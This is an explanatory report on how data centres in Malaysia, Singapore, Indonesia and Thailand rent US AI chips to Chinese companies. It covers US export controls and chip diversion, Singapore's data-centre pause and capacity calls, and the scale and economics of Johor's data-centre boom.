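# Southeast Asian data-centre hubs between US chips and Chinese customers

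## How a Chinese company comes to use US chips in Southeast Asia

Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rent computing power to Chinese technology companies, some of it from US-designed chips that those companies cannot freely buy. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Since October 2022, anyone shipping the most advanced ones to China has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Until November 2026, BIS mostly did not restrict renting the same chips over a network, which allowed a large rental trade to develop.

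US rules matter this much abroad because there are few alternatives to US-designed chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which it had chip information.

### From chip designer to tenant

A rented cluster is a set of chips, often thousands, wired together to work on a single job. Several companies may stand between the chips' designer and the cluster's user. Nvidia, the leading designer, pays a manufacturer, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make the chips. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly. Others go to a reseller or to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which builds the chips into working machines. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few major distributors supplying a diffuse worldwide network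 of small resellers, and they think tracking every chip through that network is infeasible.

Each sale transfers ownership of the chips and much of the responsibility for them. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. But they must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately stay ignorant. The reseller is also liable under US export law, even if it is a foreign company.

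The next company in line owns the finished servers. It may be a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon) or a neocloud (a company that buys AI chips mainly to rent out their computing power). W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes one such chain, in which Aivres assembles servers around Nvidia chips, Aolani acquires them, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses them. The $2.5 billion was a planned figure, and an Aolani spokesperson put the hardware the company was then operating at about $100 million, or 4% of that sum.

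Neoclouds usually borrow to buy their chips and may not own them directly. According to Contrary Research, which studies the sector for investors, a special-purpose company typically holds the chips and the rental contracts. The neocloud manages that company, but the lenders and investors can take it over if the neocloud defaults.

Under colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling for the servers, and the tenant or a third party owns them. The landlord controls physical access to the racks, but it does not need a password to the servers and normally has none. Its electricity meter shows roughly how hard the machines are working, but not what they are computing. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) relays a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese group Alibaba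 at a data centre of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. In that account, the landlord, the operator and the user were three separate companies.

The cloud seller, often the same company as the owner, opens the customer's accounts, assigns machines to them and can shut the accounts off. The customer logs in from China or anywhere else, loads its data and model, and downloads the results. It owns none of the hardware. But Noah Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Cloud companies expect a server to last about that long, so these reservations are commercially close to buying the machines.

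Cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say that they do not, Noah Tan notes. Even without monitoring, their allocation logs and bills show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose basing audits on the total computing work done, which is calculated by multiplying those two figures by the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. A run of several weeks on thousands of chips is probably the training of a large model. An auditor cannot tell from these records what the model is for or whether the named customer is a front for another company. A customer can also split its work between several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

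Nvidia does not usually find out where its chips end up. It is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to a server in a known place.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Accounts of the region often measure capacity in two units. Megawatts (MW) of IT power measure the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, with one unit equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022. A newer chip counts as more than one unit.

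A cluster in Indonesia shows how to convert megawatts into H100-equivalents. PC Gamer's article on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which claims to have tracked how Nvidia chips reached a Chinese user, describes 32 server racks with about 2,300 chips of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. That is about 72 chips per rack. Modern liquid-cooled racks take over 100 kilowatts each, according to the investment firm Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026), so one megawatt of IT power runs fewer than ten racks, or at most about 700 chips. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports at most about 1,800 H100-equivalents, and the whole cluster comes to about 5,800, on a little over 3 MW.

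The conversion works only for a building full of Blackwell chips. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a megawatt of H100s gives fewer than 800 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of ordinary web servers gives almost none. Malaysia had 54 data centres with 504.9 MW of capacity in 2024, according to a count by the trade association PIKOM reported in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*. The conversion would turn that capacity into about 900,000 H100-equivalents, even though Blackwell chips had barely begun to ship that year.

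A figure in megawatts is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the capacity is live, under construction, approved or only planned. The 605 MW that YTL gave for its park in the same article was the eventual size, and an early phase had not yet opened.

### Renting, buying through a subsidiary, and diversion

According to Noah Tan, the 2,300 Blackwell chips were in an Indonesian data centre, and INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used them remotely. PC Gamer's headline instead describes them as making their way to China. This mix-up is common, and it matters because US law treated the ways of getting access to controlled chips very differently. A Chinese company can rent them abroad, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or obtain chips smuggled into China.

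Renting chips by remote access was legal because export controls govern the movement of goods and technology, and in a rental the hardware stays where it is. The Washington think tank CNAS pointed this out in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), which said that the use of foreign clouds might become common among Chinese firms, as it later did. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how one seller, Megaspeed International, built a business on such rentals with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

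BIS could, however, write conditions about remote users into chip export licences, though Noah Tan writes that it had not historically done so. BIS seldom had the chance in the four Southeast Asian countries, because non-Chinese buyers there did not in practice need a licence. Under a narrow exception, US persons could need a licence to help train a model if they knew that it would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

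The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took limited steps towards restricting cloud access, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

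The controls of October 2022 depended largely on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips that its parent could not. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023. From then on, a seller needed a licence if the customer, wherever it was, had its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) in a D:5 country or Macau.

The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement to another section of the regulations. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, exporters could not tell whether the old requirement still applied. BIS confirmed a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the 2023 requirement was still in force. The guidance allowed bona fide data-centre operators to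 keep using the chips they already had, until further notice.

Some Chinese AI companies had meanwhile bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a South China Morning Post report that Tom's Hardware summarises. The only figure for these purchases is an unnamed source's guess of "hundreds of thousands", which Tom's Hardware applies to chips in its headline and to servers in its text. An AI server usually holds several chips, so the guess shows little more than that companies were using this route.

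Diversion means moving controlled chips to a user, place or purpose that the export rules do not allow. In the simplest case, someone orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and sends them on to China. Sending advanced chips to China without a licence has been illegal since the controls of October 2022, and BIS long presumed that it would refuse licence applications. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip trafficking, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore to China on false end-user paperwork.

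Nobody knows how many chips have gone this way. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 by all routes, not only through Southeast Asia. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI puts its median estimate of 660,000 at about a third of China's total computing capacity. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, uses estimated demand to put that capacity at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but acknowledges that this method involves guesswork. Epoch AI's median would be closer to a quarter of that total.

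One company can be involved in more than one of these routes, and they can look much the same from outside the data centre. Under the rules before November 2026, a neocloud could rent chips to a Chinese tenant. But if the neocloud's ultimate parent was Chinese, its chips needed a licence from the start, and if some of its servers were moved to China, that was diversion.

### Why Southeast Asia

The law also allowed Chinese companies to rent US chips outside Southeast Asia. Tencent, another Chinese technology group, has struck a $1.2 billion deal for chips with a cloud company in Japan, and before the new rule a Chinese company could legally have rented them in the United States. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

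Southeast Asia offered land, electricity and governments that wanted the business. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the appeal to the region's professed neutrality and its eagerness to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Alex Liew, the chairman of PIKOM, told The Star that data centres are 30% cheaper to run in Malaysia than in Singapore. He acknowledged that the constantly warm climate is a handicap because operators have to cool with water.

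The region is also close to China, and Singapore is one of Asia's main landing points for submarine cables. *"Experts" wrong again*, a newsletter post by kdwalmsley, gives the round trip for data between Shantou, on China's southern coast, and Singapore as 32.7 milliseconds. The newsletter is a weak source, but the number is plausible, because the cities are about 2,800 km apart and light in a glass fibre takes about 28 milliseconds to travel that distance and back.

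Delays of this size hardly matter for training, because the chips exchange data mainly with one another. They matter more to a company that serves shoppers and video viewers in the region, as Alibaba does with its Lazada shopping site and ByteDance with TikTok Shop. Chinese companies had come to Malaysia for that kind of business before the AI boom. Alibaba's cloud division, for example, opened a data centre there in the late 2010s.

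Chinese companies probably train models in Southeast Asia mainly because they can legally use US chips there. China has land and cheap power of its own. This fits W.Media's account, in which companies train their models in Southeast Asia and can later run them in China on Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's. Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm that specialises in Chinese AI businesses, told The Star that Chinese customers are in turn crucial to the data centres, because Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand have too little demand of their own for so much high-end computing power.

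The four countries have different parts in the trade:

- **Malaysia** is the centre of the boom, above all in the southern state of Johor. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a figure that measures money and not running capacity.
- **Indonesia** has by far the largest population of the four but is a smaller hub, and it hosts the cluster that INF Tech used.
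- **Thailand** is also a smaller hub, where Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are expanding, as Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports.
- **Singapore** is the region's established business and cable hub, but it is short of land, water and energy, and in 2019 it stopped new data-centre projects.

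## Singapore's halt on new data centres and its partial lifting

Singapore was already Southeast Asia's main data-centre hub when its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The halt formally ended in 2022, but the government has since released new capacity only in small amounts, mainly through competitions. Operators who could not build in Singapore turned to Johor, across the strait, and many accounts trace the boom there to the halt.

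### Why the government stopped

The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) explained the decision in a reply to a parliamentary question, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In the previous five years the government had approved 14 data centres on state-owned industrial land, with 768 MW of IT capacity, up from 12 with 307 MW in the five years before that. Most of the increase came from larger data centres, whose average capacity rose from about 26 MW to 55 MW.

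Data centres used 5.3% of Singapore's electricity in 2019 and about 7% in 2020, according to the communications ministry, MCI (2021). Many accounts, including Chandler's *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (2025), give the 7% figure as a reason for the halt, but it dates from the year after the halt began. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) suggests that the government was worried more about the growth it had already approved. By 2021, according to the reply, Singapore had about 1,000 MW of available IT capacity. Computers drawing that much power all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours before any cooling, or 18% of the country's electricity consumption in 2020. Data centres run well below their full capacity, but tenants can use more of it without further government approval.

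Limited land and climate policy were also reasons for the halt. Singapore covers only about 735 square kilometres. It generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, so every new data centre adds to its emissions. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which recruits foreign investors, cited the sector's use of land, water and energy and the country's obligations under the Paris Agreement. Data centres also create few jobs for the resources they use. Most have 30 to 50 permanent staff, Chandler reports.

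### A pause without a law

The government could stop construction without legislation because it controls most industrial land. It stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped companies from developing them on state land already in use. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) set out these terms in February 2021, after the MP Louis Chua asked whether a moratorium existed and when the government had announced it. MTI said the government had "informed the industry in 2019". It gave no end date and did not mention private land.

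Existing data centres kept running, and capacity continued to grow. EDB put the total at 1.4 gigawatts (1,400 MW) in May 2024, before any project approved after the pause had opened. Projects approved before the pause probably account for most of the increase since 2021, though the two official figures may not measure the same thing.

Estimates of Singapore's capacity differ. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), gave a figure of more than 1.4 GW in February 2026, and w.media's *Singapore’s Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces licensing requirements* gives more than 1.6 GW for that September. The property consultancy Knight Frank lists 1.11 GW of live IT capacity for 2025 and expects 1.154 GW by 2027. MDDI's figure includes companies' own data centres as well as cloud and colocation sites, and it may include power for cooling. Knight Frank's figures are better for comparing Singapore with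 Johor because they cover live IT capacity in both places. Under its forecast, Johor's capacity passes Singapore's in 2026.

In January 2022 MTI told parliament that it had completed its review and would be "more selective" about new data centres. MCI (2024) later called the episode a three-year pause, but a company without an earlier approval had almost no way to open a new data centre in Singapore for about seven years. The first competition produced winners only in July 2023. One of them, GDS, won capacity for a 20 MW site now held by DayOne, formerly its international arm. News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* gives 2026 as the opening date for the first phase. Equinix, a US operator, expected to open its own 20 MW site in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment*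 (2024).

### Competing for new capacity

EDB and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the digital regulator, run the competitions, each called a Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA). Operators submit proposals, and the agencies judge them on efficiency, how they would strengthen Singapore as a digital hub, and their wider economic contribution.

The main efficiency test is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overheads add 30% to the computers' consumption. EDB and IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) set a PUE limit of 1.3 for the pilot call, measured with the computers at full load. Applicants also had to reach the Platinum grade in the government's Green Mark scheme for buildings.

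The agencies first planned to award only 60 MW in the pilot, in lots of 10 to 30 MW, according to the trade publication DCD. They received more than 20 proposals and raised the total to about 80 MW, according to EDB and IMDA's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023). Two of the four awards involved Chinese companies. GDS won one, and ByteDance won another jointly with the Australian operator AirTrunk. The agencies praised the winning bids for "linking with offshore DCs to complement Singapore's capacity", so they evidently expected part of the computing to take place abroad.

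In May 2024 the government published the Green Data Centre Roadmap, promising at least 300 MW of additional capacity "in the near term". EDB added that another 200 MW would go only to operators using green energy. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) said that the 300 MW was compatible with national emissions peaking in 2028. The government also sought to get more computing out of the existing power supply. IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap* lists grants for replacing inefficient equipment and a new standard that aims to cut the energy use of IT equipment by at least 30%, partly by running it at higher temperatures.

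The second call, DC-CFA2, offered at least 200 MW of the promised capacity. EDB and IMDA's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) tightened the PUE limit to 1.25 and required green sources for at least half of each site's power. Eligible sources include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on building walls. Few of these are available in quantity in Singapore yet, so the green-power condition is probably harder to meet than the PUE limit. EDB and IMDA's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) announced the winners, who must all build on Jurong Island, the country's petrochemical centre.

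| | Pilot call | DC-CFA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW, later finalised | 200 MW, provisional |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance; Equinix; GDS; Microsoft | Digital Realty; Equinix; Keppel Data Centres; ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
| PUE limit | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green power | A plan, with no minimum share | At least 50% |

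The four winners of DC-CFA2 received 50 MW each. Two are American and two are based in Singapore, so no Chinese operator won this time. The published criteria do not mention nationality, and the agencies did not name the losing bidders, so the result is weak evidence of a policy against Chinese operators. The awards also do not show who will rent the space.

The only other route for operators is the separate Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, under which EDB can consider exceptional projects. Otherwise they may have to wait for another call, and EDB and IMDA will review the need for one only in 18 to 24 months, which means 2028. MDDI (2026) told parliament in March that Singapore has no fixed upper limit on capacity. When an MP asked in September whether the government would revise the 300 MW baseline, MDDI (2026) gave no new number.

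On 7 October 2026 Singapore's parliament put some of the state's control over the sector into law by passing the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires a licence for data centres with an IT load of at least 3 MW (CNA, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, 2026). Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, 2026). Operators may also face action if they do not deliver the economic benefits they promised.

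### What moved to Johor and what stayed

Most bidders in the second call won nothing, and the credit-rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Johor's attraction is that operators can still build there. Existing space is scarce in both markets, with Singapore's data centres more than 95% occupied in the first half of 2026 and only 0.7% of Johor's colocation capacity vacant.

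Singapore and Johor differ most clearly in land. Singapore has set aside 20 hectares of Jurong Island for a data-centre park with a planned capacity of up to 700 MW, the property news site Mingtiandi reports. The first phase of a single Johor estate, Sedenak Tech Park, covers about 280 hectares. Operators in Singapore have to build upwards, and Equinix needs nine storeys for its 20 MW.

Power is cheaper in Johor too, though Malaysia raised electricity costs for large data centres by 10% to 15% in July 2025. A director at a credit-rating firm told the property publication EdgeProp that running a data centre in Johor would still cost much less than in Singapore. She added that cost is not the main factor in choosing a site.

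Time may matter more. Singapore's pilot call took a year from opening to awards, and construction took several more. In 2023 Malaysia's main electricity utility introduced a fast track that cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12, according to the law firm White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*. A project needs other approvals besides a grid connection, so the 12-month wait is not directly comparable with the year the pilot call took. But a developer in Johor could apply at any time, whereas one in Singapore had to wait for a call and then compete with about 20 rivals.

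Johor is close enough to Singapore for all but a few uses. A Fitch analyst quoted by EdgeProp puts the delay between the two at one to two milliseconds, which is short enough for data centres in Johor to run ordinary cloud services, video streaming, online games and shopping sites for users in Singapore. High-speed traders compete over much smaller delays, so they want their machines beside the exchange's. Equipment that links telecom networks also has to sit where those networks meet. The research firm DC Byte's *Singapore Data Centre Market Snapshot* forecasts that financial and other delay-sensitive work will stay in Singapore and that work already in Johor is unlikely to move back.

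Network delays hardly affect AI training, so it is the easiest work to move. Chandler points out that Johor can compete for it with sites all over the world.

Singapore kept much of the business related to data centres. Moody's, another credit-rating agency, describes it in EdgeProp as the region's connectivity gateway because of its submarine cables, and the pilot call favoured bidders who would bring more cables and network exchanges. Companies such as Facebook and Alibaba run regional operations from the city. DayOne and Princeton Digital Group, which both build in Johor, have their headquarters in Singapore. Many of the customers who sign and pay for capacity in Johor are also Singapore companies, according to the Fitch analyst, who said this had led Malaysians to ask how much their country gains. Singapore is likewise a billing address for Nvidia chips that go elsewhere.

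### Whether the pause caused Johor's growth

Fulcrum, a commentary site on Southeast Asia, says the pause "proved the catalyst" for Johor's boom. The timing partly supports this. Singapore-based operators were expanding into Malaysia and the Philippines by early 2022, according to Mingtiandi, months before ChatGPT's release set off the AI boom. GDS planned 54 MW in Johor and 28 MW on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*.

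The choice of Johor within Malaysia is stronger evidence that Singapore mattered. Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, was an established cluster with access to the same national utility. Yet the property firm JLL counts two and a half times as much capacity under construction in Johor as in Greater Kuala Lumpur, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Other factors mattered too, since Batam is also close to Singapore but has grown much less. Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired* describes an operator that bought land in both Johor and Batam during the moratorium and built first in Johor because approvals came faster there.

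The pause explains less of the boom's size. Singapore approved an average of about 150 MW a year before 2021. At that rate it would have approved a little over 1,000 MW between 2019 and mid-2026, but the two calls awarded 280 MW. The shortfall of nearly 800 MW equals about 70% of the 1,110 MW live in Johor by mid-2026, but less than a fifth of Johor's total including projects under construction or planned. The comparison is rough because the average includes more than a year of the pause and so understates the earlier pace, but some of the displaced projects went to places other than Johor.

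AI demand better explains the rest of Malaysia's growth. Chandler reports that data-centre investment in Malaysia passed $10 billion in 2023 and then tripled in 2024, after Singapore had lifted the formal pause. *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces the growth to AI developments abroad and a series of improvised Malaysian policies that secured the investments. JLL's capital markets manager in Malaysia says that Johor has "moved beyond being a spillover market". Access to US chips gave Chinese companies another reason to come, independent of Singapore's building policy.

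The pause probably gave Johor its early start and helped concentrate later AI investment there. But Singapore could not have housed most of that investment even without the pause. YTL plans 500 MW for its Johor campus, more than Singapore has awarded in both calls combined.

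## Johor's rise as a data-centre hub

Johor had almost no data centres in 2020. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW of live IT capacity, just behind Singapore's 1,118 MW, according to Knight Frank figures in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Most of the growth came after 2023, when Johor had 94 MW. Live capacity reached about 400 MW by the end of 2024 and 897 MW a year later, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield cited by Humphreys (2026).

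### What is live and what is only planned

Much larger figures for Johor include projects that operators have not finished or even started. In *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, Yaacob (2026) reports that the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counts a project as under construction once work has begun on the site and the operator has announced an opening date. It counts a project as planned once the operator has publicly committed to it, even if building has not started.

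The state government counts approvals instead. In Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, published in late 2025, Johor state councillor Lee Ting Han gave a combined total for 15 operating data centres, 11 under construction and 25 approved. Knight Frank's pipeline figure is nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's, so it presumably includes many early-stage proposals. The best figure for applications is in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic monitor AMRO, and covers the whole country.

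| Status | Capacity | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Live in Johor | 1,110 MW | Yaacob, mid-2026 |
| Under construction in Johor | 602 MW | Yaacob, mid-2026 |
| Planned in Johor | 2,486 MW | Yaacob, mid-2026 |
| Live, under construction or approved in Johor | 5,300 MW | Nikkei Asia, late 2025 |
| Knight Frank's whole pipeline for Johor, excluding live capacity | 8,542 MW | TechRepublic, mid-2026 |
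| Applications for grid power, all Malaysia | More than 11,000 MW | AMRO, December 2024 |

Consultancies do not even agree on what counts as "under construction". JLL counts 1,500 MW in Johor, according to TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*, while Cushman & Wakefield counts 602 MW. The lower figure fits better with Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), which forecasts 1,740 MW of live capacity in 2027. Johor would have roughly that much if operators finished only the 602 MW.

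Planned projects may not go ahead. In 2025 the property companies UEM Sunrise and Logos dropped a 350 MW project in Johor a year after announcing it.

### Why the minister's figure is so large

On 4 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). That is more than the 21.3 GW peak demand that the energy ministry expects from all users in 2026, according to Bernama. But the ministry expects data centres to account for only about 2.5 GW in 2027, or 11% of national demand of 22.5 GW (The Straits Times, 2026, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*).

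Maximum demand is the most power that a site may draw from the grid, including power for cooling. A campus may not need that much until its last building is full, years after the operator applies for a connection. The 117 data centres cannot all be running, because Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the main electricity utility, was supplying only 36 in early 2026, with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 GW. Another 23, with a combined 3.8 GW, were under construction.

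These 59 projects, which total 8.3 GW, are the ones with signed supply agreements. TNB was discussing another 10 GW, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia's utility demand*. Together these come to 18.3 GW, so the minister's total probably includes later applications or proposals at an even earlier stage.

Malaysia's data centres actually drew only 1,054 MW in March 2026, less than a quarter of the maximum for the 36 operating sites and under 5% of the minister's figure. This was also less than the computers alone in Johor's live data centres could draw, which means much of the live capacity was not yet in use.

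Some of the gap comes from operators reserving more power than they need. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that the Energy Commission, the industry regulator, compared applications with customers' commitments and actual use and found signs that some were speculative. In June 2025 data centres were using 47% of the demand they had declared, and the government wanted them to use 85%. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve power early to lock in its price, because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused.

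### Sites and operators

Two of the main sites are in Kulai, a district north of the state capital, Johor Bahru. One is Sedenak Tech Park, which belongs to the property arm of JCorp, a state-owned conglomerate. The park has a high-voltage power facility and a water-recycling plant. Nikkei Asia reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Oracle are among the companies setting up there.

Princeton Digital Group, whose backers include the US private-equity firm Warburg Pincus, opened the first phase of its Sedenak campus in 2024. Bernama's *TNB Eyes 5,000 MW By 2035 To Support Malaysia's Data Centre Expansion* gives the campus a total capacity of 190 MW. The company also plans 200 MW at a nearby business park, according to Chandler.

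Kulai's other main site is YTL's campus, where the company is also building AI capacity with Nvidia's chips. YTL has doubled its planned capacity from 600 MW to 1,200 MW, citing demand from Western operators. The server makers Wiwynn and Super Micro have factories in the nearby town of Senai.

Two other large operators have foreign backers. The US firm Bain Capital backs Bridge Data Centres, which says it gets more than half of its power in Johor from solar energy (Gulf Times, *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact*, 2026). A group led by the US investment firm Blackstone bought AirTrunk in 2024, and AirTrunk plans another 280 MW in the state. Chinese companies also run their own sites in Johor, including a ZDATA data centre and a cloud region opened by Alibaba's cloud division.

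### DayOne Nusajaya

DayOne's largest campus in Johor is in Nusajaya, on the coast opposite western Singapore. Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) that the campus has 473 MW of IT power and chips equivalent to about 584,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $17.9 billion. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, and left out three older buildings.

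Builders began clearing land for the campus in June 2023. By the end of 2024, two buildings were running, with 50 MW and about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 680 per megawatt. By January 2026, four more buildings had brought the total to 240 MW and 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the campus now also uses Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, so its estimate for the newer buildings is higher, at about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

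The last four buildings are the least certain part of the estimate and account for half of the computing capacity. They looked mostly complete in April 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity, so it counted them as operational from October. If they are late, the campus will have about half the estimated capacity until they are running.

The Nusajaya total works out at about $38 million per megawatt. Princeton Digital's first campus at Sedenak cost about $10 million per megawatt, based on Chandler's figures of $1.5 billion for 150 MW. Those figures presumably exclude the tenants' servers. On that comparison, about three-quarters of the Nusajaya total is for chips and other computing equipment, which DayOne may not own.

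Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. This matters because the campus may hold nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Either a Chinese or an American tenant could have legally rented all of it before November 2026. Satellite images can show rooftop cooling equipment, but they can't identify who is using the servers.

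### What Malaysia offered

Malaysia's main tax incentive for data centres is the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme. AMRO sets out its terms. A new company can choose between two benefits:

- an investment tax allowance, which lets it deduct an amount equal to 60% or 100% of its capital spending from taxable income; or
- a tax rate of 10% or 15%, compared with the ordinary corporate rate of 24%.

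Existing companies can get an allowance of 30% or 60%, depending on conditions such as how many local people they employ, whether they help develop local suppliers, and their use of green technology. A separate programme, Malaysia Digital, can exempt companies from import duties and from limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

Johor's other main offer to developers was speed. Both DayOne and Princeton Digital used TNB's fast track for grid connections. AMRO considers Malaysia's rules for data centres more systematic than those of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and notes that investors in Indonesia have no single office that handles approvals.

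The Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone adds tax breaks, simpler customs rules and easier movement of skilled workers across the border. Late in 2025 the zone accounted for 66.2% of Johor's RM56 billion of approved investment, according to The Vibes' *Nation charts strong 3rd quarter momentum as investment and trade surge*. The zone did not start the data-centre boom, because the two governments signed the agreement in January 2025. By December 2024, 38 Malaysian data-centre projects already had power agreements for 5.9 GW.

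### What Malaysia gained

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The 86 projects made up 35.2% of all approved investment in the country. Data-centre and cloud approvals totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia's Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026), which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter. Approvals had therefore slowed before the US rule of November, though a few large projects can swing a quarter's total. Gulf Times reports that Johor alone has attracted about $35 billion since Singapore's pause.

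In 2025 Malaysia's investment authority, MIDA, approved RM152.9 billion of investment in information and communications, mostly for digital projects such as data centres. An approval lets companies spend the money over several years, and much of that money goes abroad. According to TechNode Global, MIDA projected that data centres would contribute RM14.1 billion to the economy in 2025. That is less than 1% of national output.

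The effect is visible in the national accounts, although they do not report data centres separately. Information and communications output grew by 8.9% in the last quarter of 2025, which the statistics department, DOSM (2026), linked partly to data centres. Data centres also contributed to construction growth of 6.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*.

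Imports explain most of the gap between investment and output. AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in Malaysia, mostly in construction and materials such as cement and steel. The share is probably lower for an AI campus like Nusajaya, where imported chips make up so much of the cost. Google expects construction for its planned $15 billion expansion elsewhere in Malaysia to add $1.1 billion to the economy over two years, or about 7% of the spending, as reported in 凤凰网's *谷歌150亿美元扩建马来西亚数据中心和云业务 总理安瓦尔亲自站台* (2026).

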